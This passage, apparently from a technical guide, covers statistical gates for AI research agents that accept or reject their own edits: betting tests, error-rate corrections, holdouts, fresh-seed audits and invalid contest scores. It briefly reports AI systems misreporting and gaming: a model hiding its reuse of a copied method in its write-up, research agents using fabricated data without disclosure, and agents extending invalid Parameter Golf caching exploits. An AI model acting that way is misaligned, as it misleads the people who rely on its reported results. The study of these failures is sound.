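Betting a fifth of the wealth instead of half lowers the break-even point to 55%, but even a perfect candidate then needs 17 straight wins. In one experiment in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) spread the wealth over bets of several sizes. This is valid if the agent fixes the sizes before seeing the results, but it did not always help. In a separate calculation for a small gain, their mixture of six bets had less power than a single bet of a fifth.

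The bets must also match what the agent is changing. A prompt or a finished model stays the same from one question to the next, so each question adds evidence. If the agent changes a training program, though, one trained model can be lucky on all its questions at once. When Yu simulated versions that each had their own persistent luck, false acceptances rose to between 12 and 50%. To test a training change by betting, the agent has to treat each pair of newly trained models as one bet. Eight straight wins then take 16 training runs, or 80 minutes in autoresearch.

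### The evidence for PACE

ZayxShawn tested PACE on language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K school math problems. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the prompt, and the agent scored it on the same 40 questions. A separate set of 120 questions measured the true effect of accepted edits. An accepted edit that did not raise accuracy on those 120 counted as a false acceptance.

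In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the proposer could find one large real gain by removing it. Over five seeds, the greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, of which 30 to 42% were false and 10 to 33% lowered accuracy. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. Stopping early also reduced the number of evaluations PACE needed by about 18%.

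The second experiment had no planted gain, and the models chose their words partly at random. Over three seeds, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. PACE accepted at most one edit in three runs. Under the greedy rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, the middle model lost 3.1 points on average (standard deviation 7.0), and the largest lost none.

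| Experiment | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large planted gain | Greedy | 3.0 to 3.4 | 30 to 42% |
| One large planted gain | PACE | 1.0 | 0% |
| No planted gain | Greedy | 13 to 21 | 72 to 100% |
| No planted gain | PACE | 0 to 0.3 | Too few to estimate |

These results are good evidence against accepting every higher score, but weaker evidence for PACE in particular, because a paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well in the first experiment and almost as well in the second. The 120-question check is also imprecise. If an edit changes the result on 10% of the questions, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the check would often label a small real gain as false.

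The planted gain was also unusually easy to find. If the agent uses each of the 40 questions once, even a candidate with no losses must win eight to be accepted, a gain of 20 points. Real gains of a few points therefore had almost no chance of being accepted. When ZayxShawn planted smaller gains of about 18 points, PACE kept 14 of the 18 (78%). The greedy rule kept all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

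The greedy rule accepted surprisingly many changes in the second experiment. By the theory of records, an agent that kept its best score on record would need more than half a million useless tries to log 13 improvements. The loop therefore probably rescored the incumbent in every round, which removes the hidden threshold. This may be one reason Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in accuracy in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered runs, which used new seeds and questions.

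Their preregistered runs also suggest that stricter rules can lower the final result. In these runs they tried McNemar's test at the 5% level with 16 questions, but not PACE. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the final score with McNemar's test was 7.4 points lower than with the greedy rule for one model and 12.3 points lower for the other. Another rule used half of the questions to choose a candidate and the other half to confirm it. Its final score, averaged over all tasks, was 1.6 points lower than the greedy rule's, a difference that could be due to chance.

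Yu found a similar trade-off among eight saved versions of one robot controller. The strictest rule made only 0.001 false promotions per run, but the version it chose had a success rate of 50% on the holdout tasks. The version chosen by the betting test reached 54%, and the last version reached 60%. This controller kept improving with training, the condition under which taking the last version works best. A team that wants the best final program needs a gate that lets enough real gains through as well as controlling errors.

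### Testing many candidates in one run

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. At α = 0.05, the expected number of false acceptances among 100 useless candidates can be up to five. If each had exactly a 5% chance of passing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 99.4%.

The guarantee also requires that the agent chose the candidate before seeing its results on the test questions. Hu and Tang point out that it doesn't apply if the agent scores several candidates and then tests the best one on the same questions. With four useless candidates, the chance of accepting one could be as high as 20%. The next section covers a related problem caused by reusing the questions from round to round.

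The simplest correction is a stricter α for every candidate. At α = 0.001, 100 useless candidates produce at most 0.1 false acceptances on average. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 for each of 100 candidates, the chance of one or more false acceptances in the whole run is at most 5%. The Bonferroni correction requires setting a limit on the number of tests in advance.

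Wu and colleagues avoid this limit by giving each new test a smaller share of the total. The *k*-th test gets:

α<sub>*k*</sub> = 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1))

The shares are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on. They never add up to more than 0.05, however long the run lasts. The table shows how many straight wins a candidate would need if PACE used each rule.

| Rule | 1st candidate | 10th candidate | 100th candidate | Guarantee for 100 useless candidates |
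|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 each | 8 | 8 | 8 | At most 5 expected false acceptances |
| α = 0.001 each | 18 | 18 | 18 | At most 0.1 expected false acceptances |
| Bonferroni for 100 tests | 19 | 19 | 19 | At most a 5% chance of any |
| Shrinking α | 10 | 19 | 31 | At most a 5% chance of any |

A team that lowers α without adding runs misses more real gains, as the previous section showed. Wu and colleagues measured this loss in 2,000 simulated searches of 40 proposals each, using several mixtures of good, useless and harmful changes. Testing each candidate at α = 0.05 led to at least one false acceptance in 3.4 to 4.0% of searches, and the shrinking α reduced this to 0.15 to 0.20%. The number of good changes accepted per search fell only from 5.4 to 5.0 when the larger real gains were big, but from 1.3 to 0.3 when they were small. Nearly all the false acceptances the shrinking α prevented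 were of useless changes rather than harmful ones, so preventing them improved the score only slightly.

The test was also inefficient for small gains, but a better one could not have fully solved the problem. For one small gain, the test's power fell from 29% at α = 0.05 to 5% at the tenth candidate's share of α. At that share, even the best possible test with the same maximum of 512 observations would have had only 15% power.

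A shrinking α becomes strictest just when the remaining gains are likely to be smallest. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that when an agent rewrites its own prompts, code and tools, confirming further gains can take more and more evaluation as the agent approaches the maximum score. Sengupta (2026) designed a gate with a shrinking error budget for the same kind of agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, but left it out of his main coding experiments because it took too long to run.

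Online false-discovery control instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are false, so it allows more false acceptances if there are also more real ones. Many versions give the agent a larger error budget after each acceptance. That suits a search with frequent real gains, but if the first real gain comes late, the threshold may already be too strict to accept it.

ZayxShawn tried a version that gradually forgets old tests. At α = 0.01 it lost the entire planted gain, which was worth 57 points and came from removing the harmful instruction. With only 20 questions it kept 41 points. PACE kept the full gain in both cases. The result shows that a correction can fail on the kind of change the agent is supposed to find, but it comes from one version of the method on one planted gain with three seeds, so other versions may do better.

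For most private searches, a fixed α based on the consequences of errors and on base rates is probably the best choice. For changes that later work builds on, the cut-off in the previous section was 0.00026, assuming 3% of proposals are real. This is the same as a Bonferroni correction for about 190 tests. For changes that are easy to undo, controlling the chance of even one false acceptance is usually too strict.

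### When the evidence is inconclusive

A gate with only two verdicts must reject a candidate when the evidence is too weak to accept it. This treats a promising change with too few runs like one that clearly failed. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests whether an agent's success rate reaches a required level, adds the verdict "inconclusive". The agent passes if the whole confidence interval is at or above the required level, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise needs more trials. In an example with a required rate of 85%, the lower end of the interval was initially 78.9%, so the result was inconclusive. After 200 trials with a 90% success rate, the interval ran from 85.3% to 93.5%, and the agent passed.

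The loop can accept a code change if the 95% interval for its gain lies entirely above zero, and reject it if the interval lies entirely below the minimum worthwhile gain. Suppose the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 0.0007, the minimum worthwhile gain is 0.001, and each version has four runs. The interval is then the measured gain plus or minus 0.00097.

| Measured gain | Interval | Verdict |
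|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 0.0002 to 0.0022 | Accept |
| 0.0008 | −0.0002 to 0.0018 | Inconclusive |
| −0.0002 | −0.0012 to 0.0008 | Reject |

The incumbent stays in place after an inconclusive result, but the candidate goes on a list for more runs or for a joint test with other small changes. Keeping the candidate on a list matters more if the agent learns from its failures, because a wrongly rejected change can close off a whole direction. In AutoScientists, for example, agents may not propose a value in a range that has already failed unless they explain what is different this time. Gao and colleagues partly allow for wrong rejections by recording candidates that fail their second run as near-misses. Sengupta's design puts a rejected version back in the queue if it produced a strong solution, but limits the number of retries.

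The 5% limit on accepting a useless candidate has to cover retries as well as first attempts. If the agent tests a useless candidate three times, resetting PACE's wealth to 1 each time, the chance of accepting it can reach 15%. Keeping the old wealth and adding new questions preserves the limit. A candidate with six wins and three losses, for example, would continue from its wealth of 1.4. A confidence interval for a fixed number of runs can't be extended this way, so the agent has to plan the extra runs in advance or use an interval designed for repeated looks.

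If the incumbent changes while a candidate is waiting, the candidate's wealth comes from a comparison that no longer matters. Its wealth has to restart at 1 against the new incumbent, and the gate has to count this as another test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the error budget in a part of the system that the agent can't edit. They charge each test to this budget before revealing its results, so that an interrupted test still counts.

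## Confirming the winner after the search

The winning program's score in the search log is, on average, better than its true performance, because the program won partly by luck. Confirmation runs with fresh seeds give scores that played no part in the choice, and they need little compute compared with the search.

### How much the best score overstates

Suppose an agent tries *N* equally good candidates once each, and the noise in their scores follows a bell curve. On average, the best score beats the candidates' true average by the expected maximum of *N* draws from that noise.

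| Candidates | Overstatement in units of σ | In bits per byte, if σ = 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0023 |

For four candidates the figure is 1.03σ. Hu and Tang warn that a common approximation, σ√(2 ln *N*), gives 1.67σ instead. For 100 candidates the approximation is still about a fifth too high.

These amounts are large compared with the average gain of 0.0007 per accepted change in AutoScientists. The best of 100 changes with no real effect would appear to gain more than twice that average.

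### Correcting the winner's score

Real candidates are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Let μ be the average true gain of the agent's edits, τ the standard deviation of the true gains, and *s* the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is:

μ + τ²/(τ² + *s*²) × (measured gain − μ)

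If the average edit does nothing (μ = 0), τ is 0.00035 and *s* is 0.0007, then the factor τ²/(τ² + *s*²) is 0.2. The best of 100 such candidates will measure about 0.0020 better than the incumbent, but its expected true gain is only 0.2 × 0.0020 = 0.0004. If the agent had scored each candidate by the average of four runs, *s* would be 0.00035 and the factor would be 0.5.

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. A longer search produces larger measured gains, but the formula reduces every gain by the same proportion.

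The estimate also depends on the effect of the average edit. If the average edit makes the loss worse by 0.0010, the same measured gain of 0.0020 gives an estimate of −0.0010 + 0.2 × 0.0030 = −0.0004. The winner of the search would then probably be worse than the incumbent.

To estimate τ², a team can subtract the noise variance from the variance of the logged gains. When most of the variance is noise, a small error in the noise estimate changes the result a lot. In the example, the logged gains would have a standard deviation of 0.00078. Estimating the noise standard deviation at 0.00075 instead of 0.00070 would lower the factor from 0.2 to 0.08, and estimating it at 0.00065 would raise the factor to 0.31.

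Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on instructions that language models had rewritten. They chose the best of four rewrites on 16 questions, then compared the winner's lead over the group's average on other questions with its lead on those 16. The lead on other questions was 1 to 51% as large, depending on the setting. In one run with 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and correcting them with an estimate from the loop's own log reduced the error to 0.6 points. The bell-curve version corrected too little when a few rewrites were disastrous, because these increase τ without making the good rewrites easier to tell apart.

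Over whole searches that reused the same 16 questions, the correction worked only on average. In individual settings, the error in the reported gain still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. All the candidates shared an error from the choice of questions, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it.

### What fresh seeds leave in place

Rerunning the winner with new seeds can show whether its score came from a lucky run, but it can't correct for a lucky fit to the development set. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good versions of a program on the same 500 questions. Each version happens to suit these questions a little better or worse than questions in general, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If run-to-run noise is negligible, the winner's score will be about 2.5 points too high, and rerunning it with 100 new seeds on the same questions won't reduce that error.

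Confirming a winner therefore takes new data as well as new seeds.

### An audit with fresh seeds

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* describes an audit that starts when the search stops. Jain and Linares used it on two problems in which an agent tuned the training of a small network that steers a spacecraft. The network learns by imitating an exact but slower solver. The audit has five steps:

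1. Rank the configurations in the log, treating those that differ only in their seed as one, and rerun the top few with seeds that the search never used.
2. Report the average of these new runs as the result, instead of the best single score.
3. Accept the configuration if this average beats the baseline's average by at least 2σ and every new run meets the safety rules.
4. Undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter.
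5. Rerun the simplified version with fresh seeds, and keep it only if it still passes the 2σ gate and meets the problem's target score.

In the rendezvous problem, the spacecraft must reach a target, and the score is how far away it ends up. In the docking problem, it must also fly around a forbidden sphere, and the score adds a penalty for time spent inside. Lower scores are better in both.

| | Rendezvous | Docking |
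|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the search | 57 | 23 |
| Baseline, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 m | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Best single score | 0.094 m | 0.33 |
| Accepted version, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 m | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Gain in units of the baseline's σ | 15.0 | 5.2 |

Both gains are far too large to be luck. In both problems, the audit passed over the network with the best single score because another did better over ten seeds. This is why it makes sense to rerun several leading candidates. Choosing the best of them brings back a little selection bias. With three equally good candidates and ten runs each, the best average will be about 0.27σ too good. Scoring the final choice on a fresh set of runs would remove this bias.

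The docking network met the safety rules in all ten new training runs, in that it never steered the craft into the sphere and its success rate was at least 80%. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per training run, at 95% confidence. Before using a trained network on a spacecraft, the team would also need to test that specific network in many more situations than the 128 starting positions used here.

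The audit could hide failures because it discards any new run whose training loss is more than twice that of the original run. This rule is meant to exclude runs slowed by a busy computer, but it would also remove the worst runs of a configuration that sometimes fails to train. Logging the reason for each exclusion and repeating the run with the same seed would distinguish the two cases.

### The error rate of a 2σ gate

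A 2σ gate on averages is much stricter than the 2σ rule for single runs. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.45σ, so a gain must be about 4.5 standard errors to pass. The table assumes equal noise in both versions.

| Runs of each version | Useless change passes, σ known | Useless change passes, σ estimated from the baseline runs | True gain of σ passes, σ known |
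|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1.7% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 0.08% | 1.3% |

With ten seeds and an estimated σ, the gate therefore accepts about one in 1,300 useless changes. It needs no correction for the 57 or 23 experiments in the search, because the new runs are independent of them, but it needs a small correction if the team tests several finalists.

The 2σ gate also rejects small real gains, and adding runs makes this worse. A true gain of σ passes 11% of the time with three runs of each version but only 1.3% with ten, because the measured gain tends to fall closer to the true gain, which is below the threshold. With ten runs of each version, an ordinary 1% test would require a measured gain of only 1.04σ. It would accept a true gain of 1.5σ about 85% of the time, while the 2σ gate would accept it 13% of the time. Even the stricter cut-off of 0.00026 from the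 earlier cost calculation, meant for changes on which later work builds, would require a measured gain of only 1.55σ.

The strict threshold did no harm here because the gains were very large. When the remaining gains are smaller than σ, a search should use a threshold set in standard errors and a separate minimum worthwhile gain.

### Removing edits that don't help

A winning program contains every edit the agent accepted, including useless ones. Some edits may also have helped at first and become harmful after later changes. Pruning removes both kinds. The usual method is leave-one-out pruning, in which the team undoes one edit at a time and measures the score again.

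Jain and Linares use few runs to decide whether to keep each edit. If undoing an edit makes a single run worse by at least σ, they keep the edit. Otherwise they do a second run, and drop the edit if the two runs average less than 0.5σ worse than the winner, or better than it. If σ is correct and the winner's average is known exactly, this rule drops about 21% of edits that are truly worth σ and keeps about 29% of useless ones, so the final recheck is essential.

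In the rendezvous problem, five edits mattered: those to the number of demonstrations, the length of training, the learning rate, and the width and depth of the network. Four other edits changed the batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping and activation function. Undoing any one of these four made no detectable difference, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the miss distance, so Jain and Linares kept them.

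The four edits may depend on one another. Two edits that do the same job can each look useless while the other is present. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that each edit contributes 0.023 m. The four would then add up to the observed loss, and the test would have missed them all because it used the baseline's much larger σ. Pruning should use the winner's own σ instead.

The simplified version would have passed the final 2σ gate despite the loss, since it still beat the baseline by almost 15σ. A recheck should compare the simplified version with the full winner as well as with the baseline.

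In the docking problem, only the number of demonstrations and the length of training mattered. A version with just these two edits still beat the baseline by about 5σ, met the target score and stayed safe on every seed. Jain and Linares still chose the fuller version as the best because it scored better on average and more consistently.

Prime Intellect tried pruning on a much larger scale in May 2026. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, spent two weeks on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which counts training steps. Their 10,000 or so runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 processors. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990 at the time. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they failed to improve on the baseline when the instructions required new ideas.

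Pruning took roughly 500 runs, about 5% of the total. A thorough round on the best program cut about 20 steps by removing components that were making it worse. The agent also retuned some settings in that round, so part of the gain may have come from tuning. But the program, built from individually accepted changes, had clearly become more complicated than it needed to be. Prime Intellect found that the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing them, so the instructions should schedule pruning rounds.

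The record did not last. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 later runs with 18 models, lists 2,726 steps as the best validated agent result and 2,600 as the human record.

### Using a holdout once

The simplest way to remove the effect of luck on the development set is to score the winner once on data that the search never used. The starting program needs a new score too, because it may also have been lucky or unlucky on the development set. Hu and Tang rescored both programs on 64 unused questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains. They estimate that distinguishing a gain of a few points from noise would take a few hundred questions.

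Shin (2026) added such a check to autoresearch in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The agent looked for ways to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. It ran 661 experiments across three separate searches, all scored on 65 quarters up to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored each search's winner on it once. The table gives each method's typical error (root-mean-square error) as a multiple of the error from simply averaging the forecasts.

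| Search | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | p-value on the full holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.85 |

All three winners beat the simple average during the search, but Run 3's winner did worse than the average on the holdout. Its last major step, blending in a second method, improved the search score but hurt the holdout score. Most of Run 2's advantage came from a correction for recent forecast errors. Without that correction, its holdout figure was 0.99.

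None of the holdout gains is statistically significant. The holdout has only 36 quarters, and the extreme errors of 2020 dominate it, so a real gain could easily fail the test. Shin therefore treats the p-values as descriptive. Adopting Run 2 because it did best of the three on the holdout would be a new selection, which the same 36 quarters can't confirm.

Shin also points out that an agent's language model may have learned data in training that is absent from the agent's files. A model trained on text from after 2017 may have learned roughly how the euro area's economy developed. Using data from after the model was trained would avoid this problem.

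### Reusing a holdout

A team that runs many searches can't always collect new data. Each time it uses a holdout score to decide what to do next, some information about the holdout enters the search. In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the "reusable holdout", which limits this leakage. Their method compares a program's score on the search data with its holdout score. If the two roughly agree, the team gets only the search score. If they differ by more than a set amount, the team gets the holdout score with random noise added.

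The theory behind such methods counts the possible outcomes. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a version for scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. Suppose the holdout has *n* examples, and the answers it gives could lead the search to at most *M* different programs. With probability 1 − δ, the holdout score of every one of these programs is within this distance of the truth:

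√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

The next table applies the formula to 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Use of the holdout | *M* | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score one final program | 1 | ±1.9 points |
| Score 700 programs chosen in advance | 700 | ±3.2 points |
| Answer "better" or "not better" 700 times, with exactly 20 improvements | 2.5 × 10³⁸ | ±9.6 points |
| Answer "better" or "not better" 700 times, with any number of improvements | 2⁷⁰⁰ | ±22 points |

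Letting the agent react to the answers weakens the guarantee far more than scoring many fixed programs does, but revealing fewer improvements strengthens it again. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used this idea to protect the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where participants can submit repeatedly. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the method assumes that researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best. It publishes a new score only if the error falls by more than a set step, η. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so small lucky gains reveal almost nothing. With a step of one point and a best accuracy of 80.0%, a participant whose submission scores 80.6% is still shown 80.0%, while a submission that scores 81.3% becomes the new best.

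Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version on Claude agents. The agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, which included image classification and language modeling, they did at least as well on the holdout as agents that saw full scores. The researchers limited each search to 50 queries and seven improvements. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Hiding the scores therefore does little harm to the search, at least when the remaining improvements are large enough to identify without them. An agent making very small gains might do worse without knowing how close a failed attempt came.

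They also tested a check that works without a holdout. A fresh agent received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, then tried to reproduce the result. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. In a separate test, they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, that score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents with 128-token descriptions could not reproduce any of those 38 scores, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. A gain is therefore suspect if another agent can't reproduce it from a short description, though some real gains depend on details that don't fit in one.

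### How large the gap is in practice

Early measurements suggested that agents overfit their validation data badly. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, and found that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure is an upper limit on the gain from better selection, and it exaggerates the loss from overfitting because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

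*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to inconsistent measurement. Earlier agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug could produce a false winner. In AIRA2, a separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden data, and a second hidden set determines the final choice. The agents' average standing against human competitors rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours with this system, but stayed at about the 57th without it.

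This comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. But choosing the winner on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the unused set. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, choosing on the unused set should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could still become a problem in longer searches.

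*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with 324 runs of 100 steps each. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores, each agent's average test improvement was between 0.13 and 0.19, and its average gap between validation and test improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045. For autoresearch, the gap was 0.033, about a sixth of its average improvement of 0.192. The gap counts differences in both directions, so the average overstatement is at most this large.

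The size of the development set probably explains much of the difference between studies. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops, the overstatement was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions but only 1 to 5 points with 256. Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. A strong starting point makes the problem worse because it leaves less real progress to find. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, from its own best result with 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on two tasks where the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

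### Testing at larger scale

A holdout usually comes from the same kind of data as the development set, and confirmation runs use the same size of model as the search, so neither shows whether a change will help a larger model or a longer training run. Models with more than 100 billion parameters can respond very differently to a change than the small model in the NanoGPT speedrun, especially if they have a different architecture, such as a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token.

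Some speedrun ideas transfer. The Muon optimizer, which first appeared in an early speedrun record, later helped train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other gains depend on the rules of the contest. In the last round of Prime Intellect's experiment, the learning rate followed a schedule of 3,050 steps, but the model reached the target loss at about step 2,920. Stopping before the schedule ends can be the fastest way to reach a fixed loss, but a team that always trains to the end may gain nothing from it.

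The natural test is to compare the winner and the incumbent at two or three larger sizes. Both versions need their learning rates retuned at each size, or the test may only show which one had the better learning rate. Prime Intellect saw agents make a similar mistake during the search by abandoning new optimizers before retuning basic settings such as the learning rate.

Large runs take a lot of compute, so each size may get only a few seeds, but the results can be combined. If the gain is 1.5 standard errors at each of three sizes, the combined gain is 1.5 × √3, or 2.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. The trend across sizes also matters. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.0040 in a 12-layer model, 0.0025 in an 18-layer model and 0.0012 in a 24-layer model. The change may easily pass the combined test, but its gain would be close to zero at 30 layers if the decline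 continued. A team that plans to train a much larger model would therefore have reason to reject the change, even if the gain is real at every size tested.

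## Checking that a repeatable gain is a real one

On March 27, 2026, a participant in the Parameter Golf contest submitted a language model with a claimed loss of 0.00000035 bits per byte, averaged over three seeds. The submission is number 959 in OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the contest's public list of entries. According to *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, a program that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability scores 8, OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244, and zero would mean complete certainty about every token. At the claimed loss, a million bytes of unseen text would compress to about a third of one bit, while the baseline needs 153 kilobytes.

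No 16-megabyte model can predict text that well, so the measurement was almost certainly at fault. The three seeds could still agree, because all three runs used the same evaluation. A measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + measurement error + noise

Averaging *n* runs divides the noise by √*n* but leaves the measurement error unchanged. Another entry on the list reported 0.0804, with a standard deviation of 0.00003 over three seeds. If the baseline varies as much from run to run as an ordinary entry, the apparent gain is about 2,700 standard errors, and more seeds would increase that number. The tiny standard deviation is itself suspicious, because the ordinary entry examined earlier varied about 25 times as much, and a score that barely depends on training may come mostly from the evaluation.

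### Invalid scores in Parameter Golf

Six of the 21 entries on that page of the list claimed a loss below 0.12. Most of their titles mention a cache or n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. An n-gram cache records which tokens have followed which phrases, and it can legitimately improve predictions if it contains only earlier text. The title of entry 959 also mentions a "full rescore", a method aamodbhatt describes in an entry that scored 0.0942. The program scores all the text once, builds the cache from it, and then scores the text again, so by the second pass the cache already contains the text the model is supposed to predict.

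A second fault was that the probabilities of all possible next tokens did not add up to 1, as they must for the loss to measure prediction. Idan3011 (2026) claimed a loss of 0.3922 in *Normalized N-gram + Bayesian First-Match (val_bpb 0.3922)*. When AnirudhRahul (2026) corrected the probabilities in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, the loss rose to 1.5134, worse than the baseline. Idan3011 then confirmed that the whole n-gram gain was an artifact of different phrases sharing the same place in the table, and closed the entry.

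An organizer disallowed a cache-based entry because its probabilities did not add up correctly and it used the token to be predicted when mixing them. *Return to the Competition*, by another participant, also mentions a ban on n-gram caches. But the organizers allowed some programs to learn during the evaluation. One accepted entry scored each piece of text before adapting to it, and started afresh with every new document. The valid and invalid methods differ in the order of scoring and adapting, which the final scores don't show.

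OpenAI reports that when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied and extended the idea. At its busiest, the contest received hundreds of entries a day, too many for the organizers to read, so they built a triage bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for human review. OpenAI gives no error rate for the bot. Participants also ran their own review tools, which seemed to help less experienced entrants avoid common mistakes.

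The organizers' reruns of the record entries could expose invented logs and lucky seeds, but not a faulty evaluation, which gives the same wrong score when rerun. AnirudhRahul's rerun was informative because it changed the evaluation code.

### A score that no longer measures the goal

An average can improve while an important part of the problem gets worse. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, call this "aggregate-verifier inversion". One candidate has the better overall score, but the other looks better when each part of the problem is examined separately.

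One research agent tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn, so lowering the predictions was an easy way to raise the score. But that change can ruin the predictions for boreal forest, which does burn. Of the two leading candidates, the more aggressive one scored 0.6774 overall and the gentler one 0.6767. In the boreal regions, the aggressive candidate lowered the score by 0.086 and the gentler one by only 0.004.

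An average can hide such damage. If nine regions each improve by 0.01 and the tenth worsens by 0.08, the average still rises by 0.001.

Srinivasan and Paragiri treat the overall difference of 0.0007 as noise, so the score was uninformative rather than clearly wrong. The danger came from choosing the higher score by habit. A separate language model judged the candidates region by region and rejected the higher-scoring one. This is one clean case, and they don't estimate how often such reversals occur. The agent's standard instructions already required regional checks, yet an agent working without the outside judge still made results worse in the boreal regions.

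The remedy is to list the parts that matter before the search and set the largest acceptable loss in each. The check also needs its own error rate, because a team that tests ten unaffected parts for a loss at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each part at 0.5% reduces this to about 5%, but the team then needs more runs per part to detect a real loss.

### Leaked evaluation data

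Evaluation data leaks when information about the right answers reaches the program under test. The Parameter Golf caches leaked this information during scoring, but a language model can also learn the answers in training, before the search starts. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives leakage through training as one of two reasons for abandoning that set of 500 coding problems, along with the fact that many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

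Leaks can also affect tests of research ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes InnovationEval, a test in which an agent has to invent a training method. The agent's method is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper. Some newer models had probably been trained on that paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by building on a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up.

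A leak cancels out in the comparison if it helps the incumbent and the candidate equally. It biases the comparison if the candidate's change affects how much the program benefits from the leak, for example by introducing a newer language model or a search tool.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah designed a test for leaks in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They gave an invented classification task to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole research projects, and secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the true rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, respectively. A clearly higher score would suggest that it had access to the test labels.

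No system was found to have trained on the test data in 40 runs. But in seven runs the systems used only part of the supplied data or made up their own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Some of these runs reported 100% accuracy.

A team can check for leaked answers by adding questions that don't count toward the score. Suppose it adds 100 yes-or-no questions with randomly assigned answers. A program without access to the answers should get about 50 right, and will get 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The check can't detect a program evaluated on the wrong data, so the evaluation should also record exactly which examples it scored.

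### A poorly tuned baseline

A new method can seem useful because its inventor tuned it carefully and left the old method at its original settings. The program may really have improved, but the new method gets credit for gains that came from tuning. The team then maintains extra code that it may not need.

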